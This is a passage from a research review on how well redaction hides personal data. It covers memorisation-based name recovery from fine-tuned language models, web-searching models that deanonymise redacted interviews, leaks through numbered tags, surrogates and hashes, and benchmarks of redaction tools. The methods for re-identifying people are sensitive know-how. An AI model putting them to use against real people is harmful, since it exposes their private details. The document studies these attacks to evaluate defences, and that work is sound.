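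GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, so it can't directly use the words after a gap. The attack therefore had the model continue the text before the gap many times and collected 64 candidate names from the results. It then put each candidate into the gap and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable according to the model. At best, the attack recovered 18% of names in the court cases, 15% in the emails and 6% in the reviews.

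Other copies of GPT-2, trained with differential privacy (a total ε of 8, with each training example counted as one record), restored under 1% of the names in all three collections. The protection was weaker against an attacker with a shortlist of names. Given 100 names including the right one, the protected model picked correctly 8% of the time for court cases, compared with 70% for the unprotected model and 1% for random guessing.

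Lukas and colleagues then trained a model on court cases with the personal details removed. It restored 0% of the names, and with the shortlist it did no better than chance. This confirms that the 18% came from memory of the training text. It doesn't rule out leakage from context, for two reasons. The researchers had excluded every name that GPT-2 could guess before the extra training, and those are the names that context or general knowledge reveals. They also used the same tagging software to remove names and to choose which names to test, so the test left out any name the software missed.

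Two years later, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) roughly doubled the success of this kind of attack in *R.R* ("recollect and rank"). In the recollection step, the attacker gives the model the whole masked text and asks it to repeat the text with the gaps filled, so the model can use the words on both sides of each gap. The attacker does this 40 times and uses the redaction tool Presidio to pick out candidates of the right type.

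The ranking step compares two models, the one under attack and the public model from which its developer started. For each candidate, let L be the average surprise of the attacked model at the candidate and the text after it, where a low value means that the model expected those words. Let L₀ be the same quantity for the public model. The candidate with the lowest score wins:

score = ( L − (L₀ + b) ) ÷ (L₀ + b) = L ÷ (L₀ + b) − 1

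The constant b controls how much the comparison counts. Suppose that "Smith" has L = 2.0 and L₀ = 2.1, while "Okonkwo" has L = 2.2 and L₀ = 3.5. On surprise alone, Smith wins. With b = 2, Smith scores −0.51 and Okonkwo −0.60, so Okonkwo wins, because the private training made that name so much less surprising than it had been. (The numbers are invented.)

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the attack restored 26% of hidden items in court cases, 33% in Enron emails, and 29% in a set of synthetic texts from a privacy competition. The best earlier methods restored 14%, 19% and 12%. Nearly all of the gain came from recollection, since ranking the same candidates by ordinary surprise would still have given 25%, 32% and 28%.

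These percentages cover all kinds of items, but places were easier to restore than names. Meng and colleagues suspect this is because large cities such as New York come up often and are easy to guess. They conclude that scrubbed training data is not safe, but the models they attacked had trained on the unscrubbed text. Their experiment represents the case of a developer who trains on private documents and then publishes a masked copy. They did not test any defences, including the obvious one of training on the masked copy.

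### The objection that the answers were already known

Ochs and Habernal reviewed several published attacks to support their suspicion that the attackers already had the answers. They say that the experiment by Lukas and colleagues measures the memory of a model trained on the original texts, and they cite the 0% result as proof. The same criticism applies to R.R., which they did not review. It is a fair limit on what such experiments imply about masking, but the experiments still show that a model can leak names from its training text to someone who has only a masked copy.

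One objection to Charpentier and Lison's experiments is that the language models had probably seen both the Wikipedia biographies and the court rulings in training. Charpentier and Lison concede this, since both kinds of text are on the web unmasked. But their results without background documents limit how much this exposure could have mattered. A model that remembered the rulings should have restored at least some direct identifiers without those documents, and neither model restored any.

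Ochs and Habernal have a better argument in the case of the Polish official, J. Wołąsiewicz. He represented Poland in many cases, so his name was public and appears in the other rulings. The annotators still marked it for hiding, and the scoring counted recovering it as a success.

Memory is much harder to rule out in a 2022 study by Morris and colleagues, which Ochs and Habernal also discuss. A model in that study identified some people from Wikipedia biographies with 95% of the words masked. It had trained on those biographies, and so little text remained that it probably recognised the sentence structure. Ochs and Habernal dismiss a test on celebrity biographies on similar grounds, because a model has learned a great deal about film stars however a tool alters one description of them.

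With Swiss court rulings, the answers came from newspapers. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which alone knew the identities of the people in its rulings and could check the guesses. They first ran language models without any search on 7,673 rulings from 2019, and the models identified only one person. When given the 50 most promising rulings, GPT-4 only replied that the name was not in the text. On Wikipedia pages with the subject's name masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right within five guesses 71% of the time. This gap would be expected if the Wikipedia result depended heavily on memory.

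The researchers had also identified the people in seven rulings by hand, by matching details such as the file number or the length of the sentence to news reports. For each ruling, they gathered about 100 related articles. They added 1,000 unrelated ones and used a program to find the five passages closest to a summary of the ruling. With those passages, GPT-4 named five of the seven people, though it gave the full name of only one. No model named anyone without the articles. A single article was usually not enough, because different reports mentioned different facts.

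The researchers chose these seven rulings because they knew that identification was possible, so the success rate of five out of seven does not apply to court rulings in general. Nyffenegger and colleagues described the risk as minimal in the vast majority of cases, at least with the models of 2023.

Ochs and Habernal argue that this experiment doesn't count against redaction at all, since the newspapers had already printed the names. They are right about the names, but the ruling may contain medical or financial details that no newspaper printed, and anyone who links the name to the ruling learns those details about a known person. Re-identification is harmful enough that, over about a decade, at least 18 convicted people in Switzerland asked to change their names after it happened to them.

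### Two small tests on obscure text

Ochs and Habernal wanted to attack private documents that no model could have seen, so they asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked ones. The board refused. It considered research on leaked personal data illegal without the consent of the people concerned, worried that a successful attack would endanger documents already in circulation, and suggested synthetic data instead. Ochs and Habernal don't trust synthetic data for this purpose, because the model that generates the documents and the model that attacks them may have similar biases. If both tend to use the name James Smith, for example, the attacking model will make correct guesses that it wouldn't make on real documents.

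The researchers looked for real text that was public but obscure. Their first set was 28 Czech court notices from October 2018, which they machine-translated into English. Czech courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files had stayed online, and the researchers found their addresses by luck. The second set was 41 transcripts of YouTube travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views. All the videos appeared after 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the open model used as the attacker, so the model's training data can't have included the transcripts.

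The researchers masked both sets with standard tools. The model had to list any clues it saw and then make three guesses for each gap, and only an exact match counted.

| | Czech court notices | Travel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Masked spans | 805 | 1,120 |
| All spans restored | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Names of people | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Places | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Best result on one document | 36% | 52% |
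| Documents with nothing restored | 11 of 28 | 10 of 41 |

The model restored 0.8% of the 243 masked names in the Czech notices, which is two names. Both appear to come from one document, where the sentence certifying a true copy of the original appeared three times with the same person's name. Presidio masked the name twice but missed it once, and the model copied the visible name into the two gaps. The model therefore appears to have inferred no name that Presidio had hidden completely.

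A single missed mention can therefore reveal more than one span. If a document mentions a name twenty times, a tool that catches 95% of mentions will typically leave one visible, and a reader who can tell that the other nineteen masks cover the same person can then fill them in. Counting missed mentions individually understates this damage. A better measure would be the share of people whose every mention the tool hid.

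Clues other than names can start the same chain of inferences. One video transcript still contained the words "I Love NY gift shop" and a description of giant billboards and crowds. The model inferred that the family was in New York, and so guessed Times Square for another gap. Knowing the country then helps with restoring nationalities, which had the highest score of any category in the videos, at 29%.

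The 15.5% figure for names in the videos is misleadingly high. The masking tool doesn't distinguish between public figures and private people, so the restored names included Buddha, Monty Python and Murasaki Shikibu, the medieval Japanese author. The model failed to restore the names of the video makers when they introduced themselves.

Common names can also inflate a score. When the Czech notices gave no useful context, the model fell back on some of the most common Czech names, such as Jan Novák. Nobody in the notices had those names, but if a Jan Novák had appeared, the guess would have counted as a success. Ochs and Habernal point out that the people whose names reveal least about them would then appear to be most at risk. A correct guess of this kind isn't leakage, because the model would have made it without the document. A fair test therefore needs a baseline for blind guessing. Nyffenegger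 and colleagues included one for their Wikipedia pages by pairing the most common English first names and surnames.

Exact matching can also understate how much a model recovers. For one gap in the New York transcript, the model guessed New York City, NYC and Manhattan. The hidden words were "New York", so the guesses counted as a failure.

The 19% is reasonable evidence that masking place names in a detailed travel story doesn't hide where it happened. Ochs and Habernal are suspicious of the video results because the model's training data covered famous places, but this seems too strict. The model had never seen these transcripts, and it recognised Times Square from a description, as a well-travelled reader would. The experiment was meant to look for this kind of inference from context. Neither set shows any sign of leaking private people's names beyond the tool's own misses, but 69 documents,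 one prompt and one model from 2025 give only weak reassurance.

### Attackers who already know the person

Some attackers start with the name of a person whose record they want to find in a redacted collection. An employer, a former partner or an insurer, for example, may already know several things about that person. Ochs and Habernal regard such background knowledge as a flaw in an experiment, but these attackers have it in practice.

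In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) designed a test based on this attacker. They broke each original record into single facts, then chose three at random and reworded them to represent what the attacker knew. A search model retrieved the redacted record that best matched the three facts, and a language model compared that record with the original to see how much information had survived.

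In one example, a patient goes to a book club, lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago, and sleeps in. A friend could know all of this. The matching record omits her name but shows that she is depressed and has started to use marijuana. Restoring the masked words would add little, because the attacker already knows her name and can read the rest of the record.

On a set of medical cases, the researchers found that 74% of the information was still available after redaction with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This figure measures how much content survived, not how many patients an attacker could identify. The cases come from questions in the US medical licensing exam, so the patients are fictional, and the tool is supposed to leave medical content readable. In the test, the attacker's three facts always come from a record in the collection, while a real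 attacker may not know whether the person is in it.

The memory objection has little force here because the attack matches known facts to visible text and doesn't depend on a model having memorised a version with names. Xin and colleagues also tested synthetic records generated under differential privacy. These records protected people best, but they were so poor that they were less useful for answering the exam questions than having no patient notes at all.

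### Models that search the web

A stranger can now collect background knowledge automatically by giving a redacted text to a model that can search the web. In several 2026 studies, researchers did this with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published with identifying details removed. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI in their work.

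Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the interviewed scientists mentioned a publication. A model with web search matched six of those interviews to specific papers with very high confidence, and Li confirmed all six by hand, comparing methods, timelines and team members. Several interviewees were vague at first and gave the identifying details only when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. In a seventh case, the paper seemed to be still under review, so the interview may become identifiable once the paper is published, even if the redacted text stays the same.

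Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these figures, because the true names aren't public. For the same reason, the models can't have memorised a published version that included the names.

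Wen and Li created their own interviews so that they would know the correct answers. They collected facts about 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, using web pages that these people had linked to. A language model turned the facts into interviews, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell the results from real interviews. The attacking models could make up to ten searches for each transcript, and the researchers blocked results from the Reddit forum.

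The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of transcripts. Among the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, so an attacker could tell which answers to trust.

The study separates memory from search more directly than the earlier ones. Without web access, three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named 15% to 28% of the people. The transcripts were new, so the models can't have memorised them, but they had evidently learned about the people. With search on, Kimi K3 identified 22% of the interviewees by putting the right name into a query before, or at the same time as, the name first appeared in its results. It identified another 19% by reading the name in its results first. In a repeat of the test without search, Kimi K3 could still name 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% in the second.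 Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (at its highest reasoning effort) relied much more on search, finding the name that way three to five times as often as they proposed it themselves.

So the objection about memory applies to perhaps half of some models' successes and far fewer of others'. The objection that the information was already public applies by design to everyone in the study, because these people had advertised themselves online and the interviews drew on the same pages that a search would find. That probably explains much of the gap between 48% here and 3.4% in the real interviews, although the 3.4% comes from a single smaller model and counts only matches that passed the checks. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as the risk for the general population. But a scientist whose papers are online may still have told an interviewer things about colleagues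 or employers that appear nowhere else, and identifying the scientist attaches those remarks to a name.

Using Presidio to mask more names did little to prevent identification. The researchers ran the tool on 143 transcripts that at least one of twelve set-ups had identified. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still succeeded on 85% of the transcripts. Presidio had changed only 0.4% of the characters, because the identifying details were mostly in ordinary wording, such as a job description together with a project and a period of time.

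Other defences worked better. The researchers trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to mark the phrases that had led to identification. Removing those phrases changed 2.6% of the characters and cut the attacks' average success rate to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones had about the same effect, but some attacking models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

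An instruction not to identify anyone lowered the average further, to 22%, but it mainly affected the final answer. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody under this instruction, but its searches had retrieved the person's name for 62% of the transcripts.

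## Evidence on the form of the placeholder

Most attacks on redacted text use one kind of placeholder and vary what the attacker knows. To test the placeholder's effect, researchers have to keep the text and the hidden spans the same and change only the placeholder.

No experiment is needed to show that numbered tags reveal at least as much as type tags, and type tags at least as much as a uniform mask. Anyone who has a text with numbered tags can delete the numbers to get type tags, then replace every tag with XXXX to get a uniform mask. Any extra information is present in the text even if an attacker fails to use it.

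| Form | Position and number of gaps | Length | Kind | Which mentions match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Roughly, from broken grammar | No | Sometimes, from grammar | No |
| Uniform mask (XXXX) | Yes | No | No | No |
| One asterisk per character | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, from the length | Partly, since masks of different lengths hide different strings |
| Type tag | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Numbered tag | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, usually within one document |
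| Stable hash | Yes | No | Only if labelled | Yes, wherever the tool uses the same method |
| Surrogate | Only if the observer can spot the false values | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the tool reuses surrogates |

### Masks and tags

No published experiment seems to have measured how much length-matched asterisks help a language model guess a hidden span. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) compared type tags, random strings and XXXX, but tested only how useful the text remained. XXXX hides the span's length and lowered classifier scores on court cases by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is little reason to match the length unless a page layout depends on it.

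SlotGuard is a tool that hides private details in an AI agent's transcript before the transcript goes to the model's provider. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) planted 852 passwords, keys and similar credentials in 200 simulated sessions. Type tags disclosed the kind of credential every time, and fake credentials in the same format never did. This result is close to a tautology, because Xia and Park counted only whether the replacement's label named the kind. They warn that an observer may still infer the kind from the format. If a service starts all its keys with the same few letters and the tool keeps those letters, a fake key reveals the kind just as a label would.

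Unlike a partial mask, a fake credential reveals nothing about the real one except its format, provided the tool draws it at random from all strings of that format. With either form of placeholder, however, 23.5% of the planted credentials could still be recovered in full, because the transcript had split them into pieces that the tool didn't connect.

Numbered tags can combine with the surrounding text to reveal information in ways that are hard to foresee. *Man vs the machine* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) reprints a description of Mick Jagger redacted by Textwash, a tool that numbers its tags. The description mentions a song about the singer's dancing, with a title ending in "like PERSON_LASTNAME_1". The same tag replaces the singer's surname, so a reader learns that the title contains it and could easily guess "Moves Like Jagger". An unnumbered tag would not have shown that the two names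 were the same.

In other texts, numbering the placeholders adds little. The applicant in a European human rights judgment is usually named once and then mentioned a median of 17 more times by role, for instance as "the applicant", so readers can follow the person without numbered placeholders. Nobody appears to have measured how much numbering helps attackers in general.

### The celebrity test

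Patsakis and Lykousas ran the best-known early test of whether language models can identify people from redacted descriptions. They used 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities known in Britain. For an earlier study, 200 paid participants had written the descriptions, which were then redacted with Textwash. GPT-3.5 named the right celebrity on its first guess for 72.6% of the descriptions, compared with 26.4% for human guessers in the earlier study.

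This result is about deletion, because the researchers stripped out the type tags before giving the model the text, though people often cite it as a result about the tags. Ochs and Habernal give the success rate as 59%, which seems to come from a different test. In that test, GPT-3.5 listed the identifying words in the 784 descriptions whose subjects it had already named, the researchers removed those words from the original texts, and the model still named 459 of the celebrities (58.5%).

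The journal version, *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, adds a test with surrogates. A program called Faker supplied false names, cities and occupations, and random numbers from 1 to 10 replaced the real ones. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 named nobody correctly. It repeated the false names or complained about the contradictions, such as a ten-year-old who was married with two children. The researchers then told it that names, dates, places and numbers might be false and that it should go by careers and achievements. It got 50.4% right on the first guess. (The figures for a second guess contradict each other: 75 further successes would bring the total to 57%, not the 69% in the paper.)

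Most of the apparent protection disappeared when the instructions changed. The remaining gap between 72.6% and 50.4% doesn't reliably measure how much surrogates hide, because the two tests used different prompts and some of the surrogates were absurd.

Ochs and Habernal object that all the subjects were famous. They also point out that one redacted description of an actress and activist fits both Emma Watson and Angelina Jolie. If the model answers "Emma Watson", the answer counts as a success or a failure depending on which of them the researchers had included, though the redaction is equally good in both cases. Because the subjects were famous, the 72.6% cannot be applied to ordinary people. This weakens the finding about prompts less, since the same celebrities appeared in both surrogate tests.

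### Tags and surrogates over the same spans

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary only the placeholder and measure recovery. The clearest is in *The Text Beside the Image*, where Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) replaced the same spans with surrogates in one copy of each text and with unnumbered type tags in another. An attacking model, gpt-oss-120b, then had to pick the right name for one marked mention from a list of ten. On unredacted court judgments it was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

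| Texts | Right name behind a surrogate | Right name behind a type tag |
|---|---|---|
| European court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| News and other public texts | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| German clinical letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

Maier and colleagues think surrogates look much safer in the first two rows because the model remembered the public texts, rather than because surrogates protect better. In their view, a neutral tag let the model recall the real name, while a false name interfered with that recall. The protection is also fragile because surrogates can be turned back into tags. When the researchers did this, the result matched the tagged copy character for character in all 1,268 judgments and all 5,994 public texts. An attacker who does the same has the 34% text to work with instead of the 11% one.

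To do this, the attacker must know which names are false. That is easiest when the redaction tool misses very few names, because then nearly every name in the text is a surrogate. Telling the model about the scheme, without changing the text, raised its success on the judgments from 11.0% to 16.5%.

The clinical letters are weak evidence that neither form of placeholder leaks anything when the text is private, because the researchers had inserted made-up names into letters that were already redacted. Nothing in such a letter depends on the name, so no attacker could infer it from the context.

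*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Realistic dummy values lowered an attacker's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points compared with type tags, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 6.0. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 messages in which a Claude model was instructed to recover the original values behind surrogates and recovered none. That trial did not compare surrogates with tags, and when a tool replaces a phone number with a random one, the new number contains no information about the original.

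### Real names among false ones

Surrogates also make it hard to spot a real name that redaction missed, a benefit researchers call "hiding in plain sight". These experiments don't measure it.

Ochs and Habernal cite a 2020 experiment by Carrell and colleagues as evidence that attacking redacted text takes a lot of effort. The experiment used clinical documents from two healthcare organisations. A typical automated tool searched for identifying details, and a program replaced those it found with realistic false ones. Four readers then searched 200 of the resulting documents for real details that the tool had missed. Two of the four readers worked at the organisation the documents came from.

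People actively looking for the missed details found 26.8% of them on average, and only 37.2% of the details they flagged were real. They found 23% of the missed patient names, 45% of organisation names and 9% of ages. The insiders found 32% of the missed details, and the outsiders found 22%.

An automated attack that Carrell and colleagues had published the year before did much better. They called it a parrot attack because the attacker imitates the defender. The attacker had 800 redacted clinic notes, marked by hand everything in half of them that looked like an identifying detail, trained a detector on those marked notes, and ran it on the other half. If the new detector missed a name that a person could see, the defender's detector had probably missed it too, so the name was probably real.

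This attack correctly flagged 211 of 310 real details (68%) and wrongly flagged 191 false ones. The human readers had different notes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a defender shouldn't rely on the lower one. Both experiments predate current language models, so an attack today could exceed 68%.

How the tool repeats its surrogates also matters. Suppose a note mentions a patient called Sandy seven times, and the tool misses one mention. If it replaces the other six with "Sara", the one "Sandy" stands out, and the reader can guess that both names belong to the patient. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) compares this consistent method with two others. One draws a new name for every mention. The other, which the paper proposes, flips a coin at each mention to either keep the last surrogate or draw a new one.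 The result might be Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria. Because several names repeat, even two or three missed mentions of "Sandy" blend in.

A simulation used 3,617 hospital documents that contained an average of 388 highly identifying details each, such as patient names and record numbers. With that many details, a tool that misses one in a thousand still leaves at least one exposed in 27.1% of documents if it uses consistent surrogates, compared with 0.1% if it uses the coin-flip method.

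The improvement depends on the simulation counting a leak only when the real value appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. A real attacker has other clues, such as where the surrogates came from. Osborne and colleagues took their false names from Faker, whose lists are public, so an attacker can look for names that aren't on them. They propose using private lists instead. They haven't tested the method against parrot attacks or language models. Changing a patient's name partway through a document also makes the text harder to follow.

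*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) found that detectors spot Faker's very regular values more easily than real ones, which undermines hiding in plain sight. The study also examined a commercial tool, and a language model judged that 73.6% of its surrogate names and places suited the document's language and region, compared with 85.4% of the originals. Nobody had checked the model's reliability as a judge, but if the gap is real, the names that fit best are somewhat more likely to be genuine.

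Matching substitute names more closely to the originals would hide missed names better but reveal more about the replaced ones. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's hospital system considers gender but not ethnicity when it replaces a name. The substitutes may therefore reveal a patient's gender, though pronouns usually do so anyway, and a missed name from a minority group may stand out.

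### Hashes and secret keys

A hash gives little protection when an attacker can try every possible value. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so it can try them all in under 17 minutes.

A longer code doesn't help, because the attacker searches through the possible numbers rather than the possible codes. SHA-256, a popular method, produces 256-bit codes, but the uncertainty about the number is only log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. Some systems add a random string to each value before hashing and store the string beside the code. This is only a small obstacle. The attacker can no longer use one finished list against every code, but repeating the search takes just 17 minutes per code.

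A keyed hash such as HMAC computes the code from both the value and a long random key that only the operator has. Without the key, the attacker can't compute codes for candidate values to compare with the placeholder. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Maier and colleagues used keyed codes to choose their surrogates and note that European guidance regards this technique as robust.

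The key protects against this search but not against three other problems:

- Anyone who steals the key can run the billion-number search as before.
- If outsiders can submit text to the redaction tool, they can enter a guess and see whether it produces the same code. They need no key for that, only enough attempts.
- The same value still gives the same code, so an observer can collect everything about one unnamed person. SlotGuard limits this by using a new key for each session, but Xia and Park point out that repeated context can still link two sessions.

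Maier and colleagues tested attacks on stable surrogates. One matched the most frequent surrogates with the most common real names and identified nobody in any of four collections. Another compared the words around mentions of each person with profiles built from other documents. On Enron emails, it ranked the right person first in 72% of cases before redaction and 0.9% after. With a trained attacker, the rate after redaction was 3.9%. Random guessing among the 3,697 people would succeed 0.03% of the time.

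This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the redaction was extremely heavy. It replaced anything that any of 13 detectors flagged, which altered 38% of the ordinary words in the emails, and the attack relies on those words. When the researchers required two detectors to agree, the success rate of the untrained attack rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. This change left both more real names and more context in the text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

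A key also can't protect information that the tool preserves on purpose. The clinical notes in *SHIELD* (2026) keep the length and character pattern of each record number. A keyed hash sets a shift of between 3 and 90 days for each patient, and all of that patient's dates move by that amount. This preserves the intervals between events, which researchers need. But a neighbour who knows the true date of one operation and can find it in the notes can calculate the shift and then every other date in the record.

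### Pseudonymised data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls data pseudonymised when linking them to a person requires separately held information. Ochs and Habernal note that this definition allows someone to keep the list that connects the substitutes to the originals. Numbered tags with a stored list and keyed codes can both qualify. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so whether it covers pseudonymised data held by a recipient without the list depends on whether they are still personal data for that recipient.

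The EU's Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. The case fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

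The Court held that pseudonymised data remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key. For a recipient, they are personal data only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people, including cross-checking with other information. Removing the names and withholding the key is therefore not enough if the recipient can work out who someone is from the remaining text.

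A company that sends prompts with numbered tags to a model provider and keeps the list of names is in a similar position to the SRB. The experiments on context and web search help show which means of identification a recipient has, so they are legally relevant under the ruling's test, although the ruling did not concern language models. The company's own duties don't depend on those means. The Court judged the duty to inform from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments, so the SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

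## Benchmarks of redaction tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of test texts with a scoring rule, used to compare tools on the same material. Most benchmarks of redaction tools measure detection. People or programs mark the sensitive spans in advance, and the score depends on how many of those spans the tool hides. A few benchmarks measure inference by checking whether a reader could still work out a protected fact from the redacted text.

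A tool can score perfectly on detection and still let readers infer what it hid. In an invented example, a note reads, "Helen Marsh, who runs the island's only pharmacy, will be away until 9 June for alcohol treatment." An annotator marks the name and the date, and a tool returns "[PERSON], who runs the island's only pharmacy, will be away until [DATE] for alcohol treatment." The tool gets a perfect detection score because it hid both marked spans and nothing else, but anyone on the island can still tell who is in treatment.

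### Detection scores

Researchers usually report a tool's recall and precision in detection. Recall (R) is the share of marked spans that the tool hid, and precision (P) is the share of the tool's redactions that were on marked spans. F1 combines them as 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low if either is low. Recall matters more for privacy, because a missed name stays in the text, while an unnecessary redaction only makes the text less useful.

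Recall on synthetic text is often very high. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of language models on 1,000 held-out synthetic examples. The best, a DeepSeek model with extra training for the task, hid 98.1% of the marked spans, or 96.0% if the tag also had to name the right type. A much smaller BERT-based classifier hid 98.2%.

The same study reports a leakage score, which divides the number of exposed sensitive tokens (words or pieces of words) by the length of the whole output. The best models scored 0.002, or one exposed token in 500. An exposed surname therefore counts half as much in a document twice as long. The score also covers only spans that the tool missed, so it doesn't measure what a reader can infer. The figures should be treated with some caution because one set-up has a score of 0.205 in one table and 0.028 in another.

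OpenAI's Privacy Filter shows how much a detection score depends on the test. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% and a recall of 98% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual dataset. Staff reviewed the model's apparent mistakes and found that many were errors in the dataset's labels. Correcting the labels raised F1 to 97.4%. This figure may be slightly too high, because reviewing only a model's apparent mistakes mostly finds the label errors that lowered its score.

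Later, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the tool without further training on 32 test sets. Five of the results show the range:

| Test text | F1 |
|---|---|
| General synthetic text with personal details | 0.855 |
| English customer support messages | 0.596 |
| Synthetic medical consultations | 0.464 |
| English encyclopaedia-style text, names of people only | 0.397 |
| The same kind of text in Ukrainian | 0.027 |

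The low F1 in the medical result overstates the privacy risk, because it comes mostly from redactions that matched no marked span. Recall was 82%, while precision was only 32%. Uppala counts a redaction as correct only if it starts and ends at exactly the right characters, so some of these redactions may have covered the right name plus a comma. *ASIRF* (2026), which also uses Privacy Filter for comparison, gives credit for partial overlap, so its scores aren't comparable with Uppala's.

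Some of the misses in the encyclopaedia-style tests are probably deliberate, because OpenAI designed the tool not to redact public information. But that applies to both English and Ukrainian, so it can't explain the gap between them. An operator with Ukrainian text shouldn't use this tool without retraining it.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark defines each type of personal information. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) scored several detectors twice on the same examples, once against the original labels and once against labels that follow the paper's own definitions. One detector's recall for driving licence numbers was 30% under the original labels and 87% under the new ones. Its recall for email addresses, which everyone defines the same way, was 99.7% both times.

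Privacy Filter has eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has none for employers, occupations or illnesses. According to OpenAI's model card, the training policy often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person. The pharmacist's note is correctly redacted under that policy, and OpenAI accordingly warns users not to treat the tool as a guarantee of anonymity. Yashwant and colleagues reported perfect detection scores but did not test whether a reader could identify the applicants from what was left in their résumés.

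### Details that people disagree about

In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to make detection tests more realistic. Their benchmark has 200 documents, including tax forms, medical notes, emails and server logs. They based 101 on real documents, many of them public forms, and generated the other 99. A typical document has 108 marked items, compared with 3 in a widely used synthetic dataset.

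The researchers still needed language models to invent many of the personal details, and the invented details followed patterns. Phone numbers contained 555, keys contained strings such as "a1b2c3", and the same few surnames recurred. The researchers removed these patterns from their own documents but say they noticed them in many other benchmarks. A detector can learn to spot such patterns and then do worse on real data, though the researchers did not measure how much worse.

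The benchmark divides sensitive items into two groups. Mandatory items, such as passwords, must always go. Contextual items may or may not be private depending on the situation. In one example, a car's number plate is mandatory and "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual. The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, is

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for partly hidden contextual items + penalties for unnecessary redactions)

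Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A tool hides three of them completely and half the characters of the fourth, so the top of the fraction is 3.5. It also hides half of one contextual item, for a penalty of 0.5, and part of a harmless phrase, for a penalty of 1. The score is 3.5 ÷ (4 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.64. (Hiding an entire harmless stretch between two items usually costs 2.)

A tool incurs no penalty for hiding a contextual item completely, and normally none for leaving it alone, because people disagree about whether to hide these items. In a study with 85 participants, they left 94% of harmless text alone and hid 89% of mandatory items, but only 48% of contextual items. Some participants hid nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any. Two participants who read the same contextual item disagreed on whether to hide it about a third of the time.

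Making these items optional is fair to the tools, but it means a tool can score 1.0 and leave every contextual detail in place, including any indirect identifiers. The benchmark also assumes that whoever receives the text can't consult outside sources, and it leaves re-identification to a future version. That assumption excludes the models with web search that identified anonymous interviewees.

Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on average. The researchers also asked four large general-purpose models to redact each document with a file-editing tool, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.71. On 48 of the documents that the participants had also redacted, their majority decisions scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.81. These were leading models in spring 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

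The averages hide large differences between documents:

| Tool | Mean | Median | Level that the worst fifth of documents didn't exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

GLM-5.1 did about as well as GPT-5.4 on a typical document but scored at or near zero on a fifth of all documents. Scores also varied by document type. Privacy Filter averaged 0.78 on legal documents and 0.23 on logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.44 on logs. Either tool's overall mean is therefore a poor guide for an operator who wants to redact an AI system's logs.

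### Testing whether a fact survives

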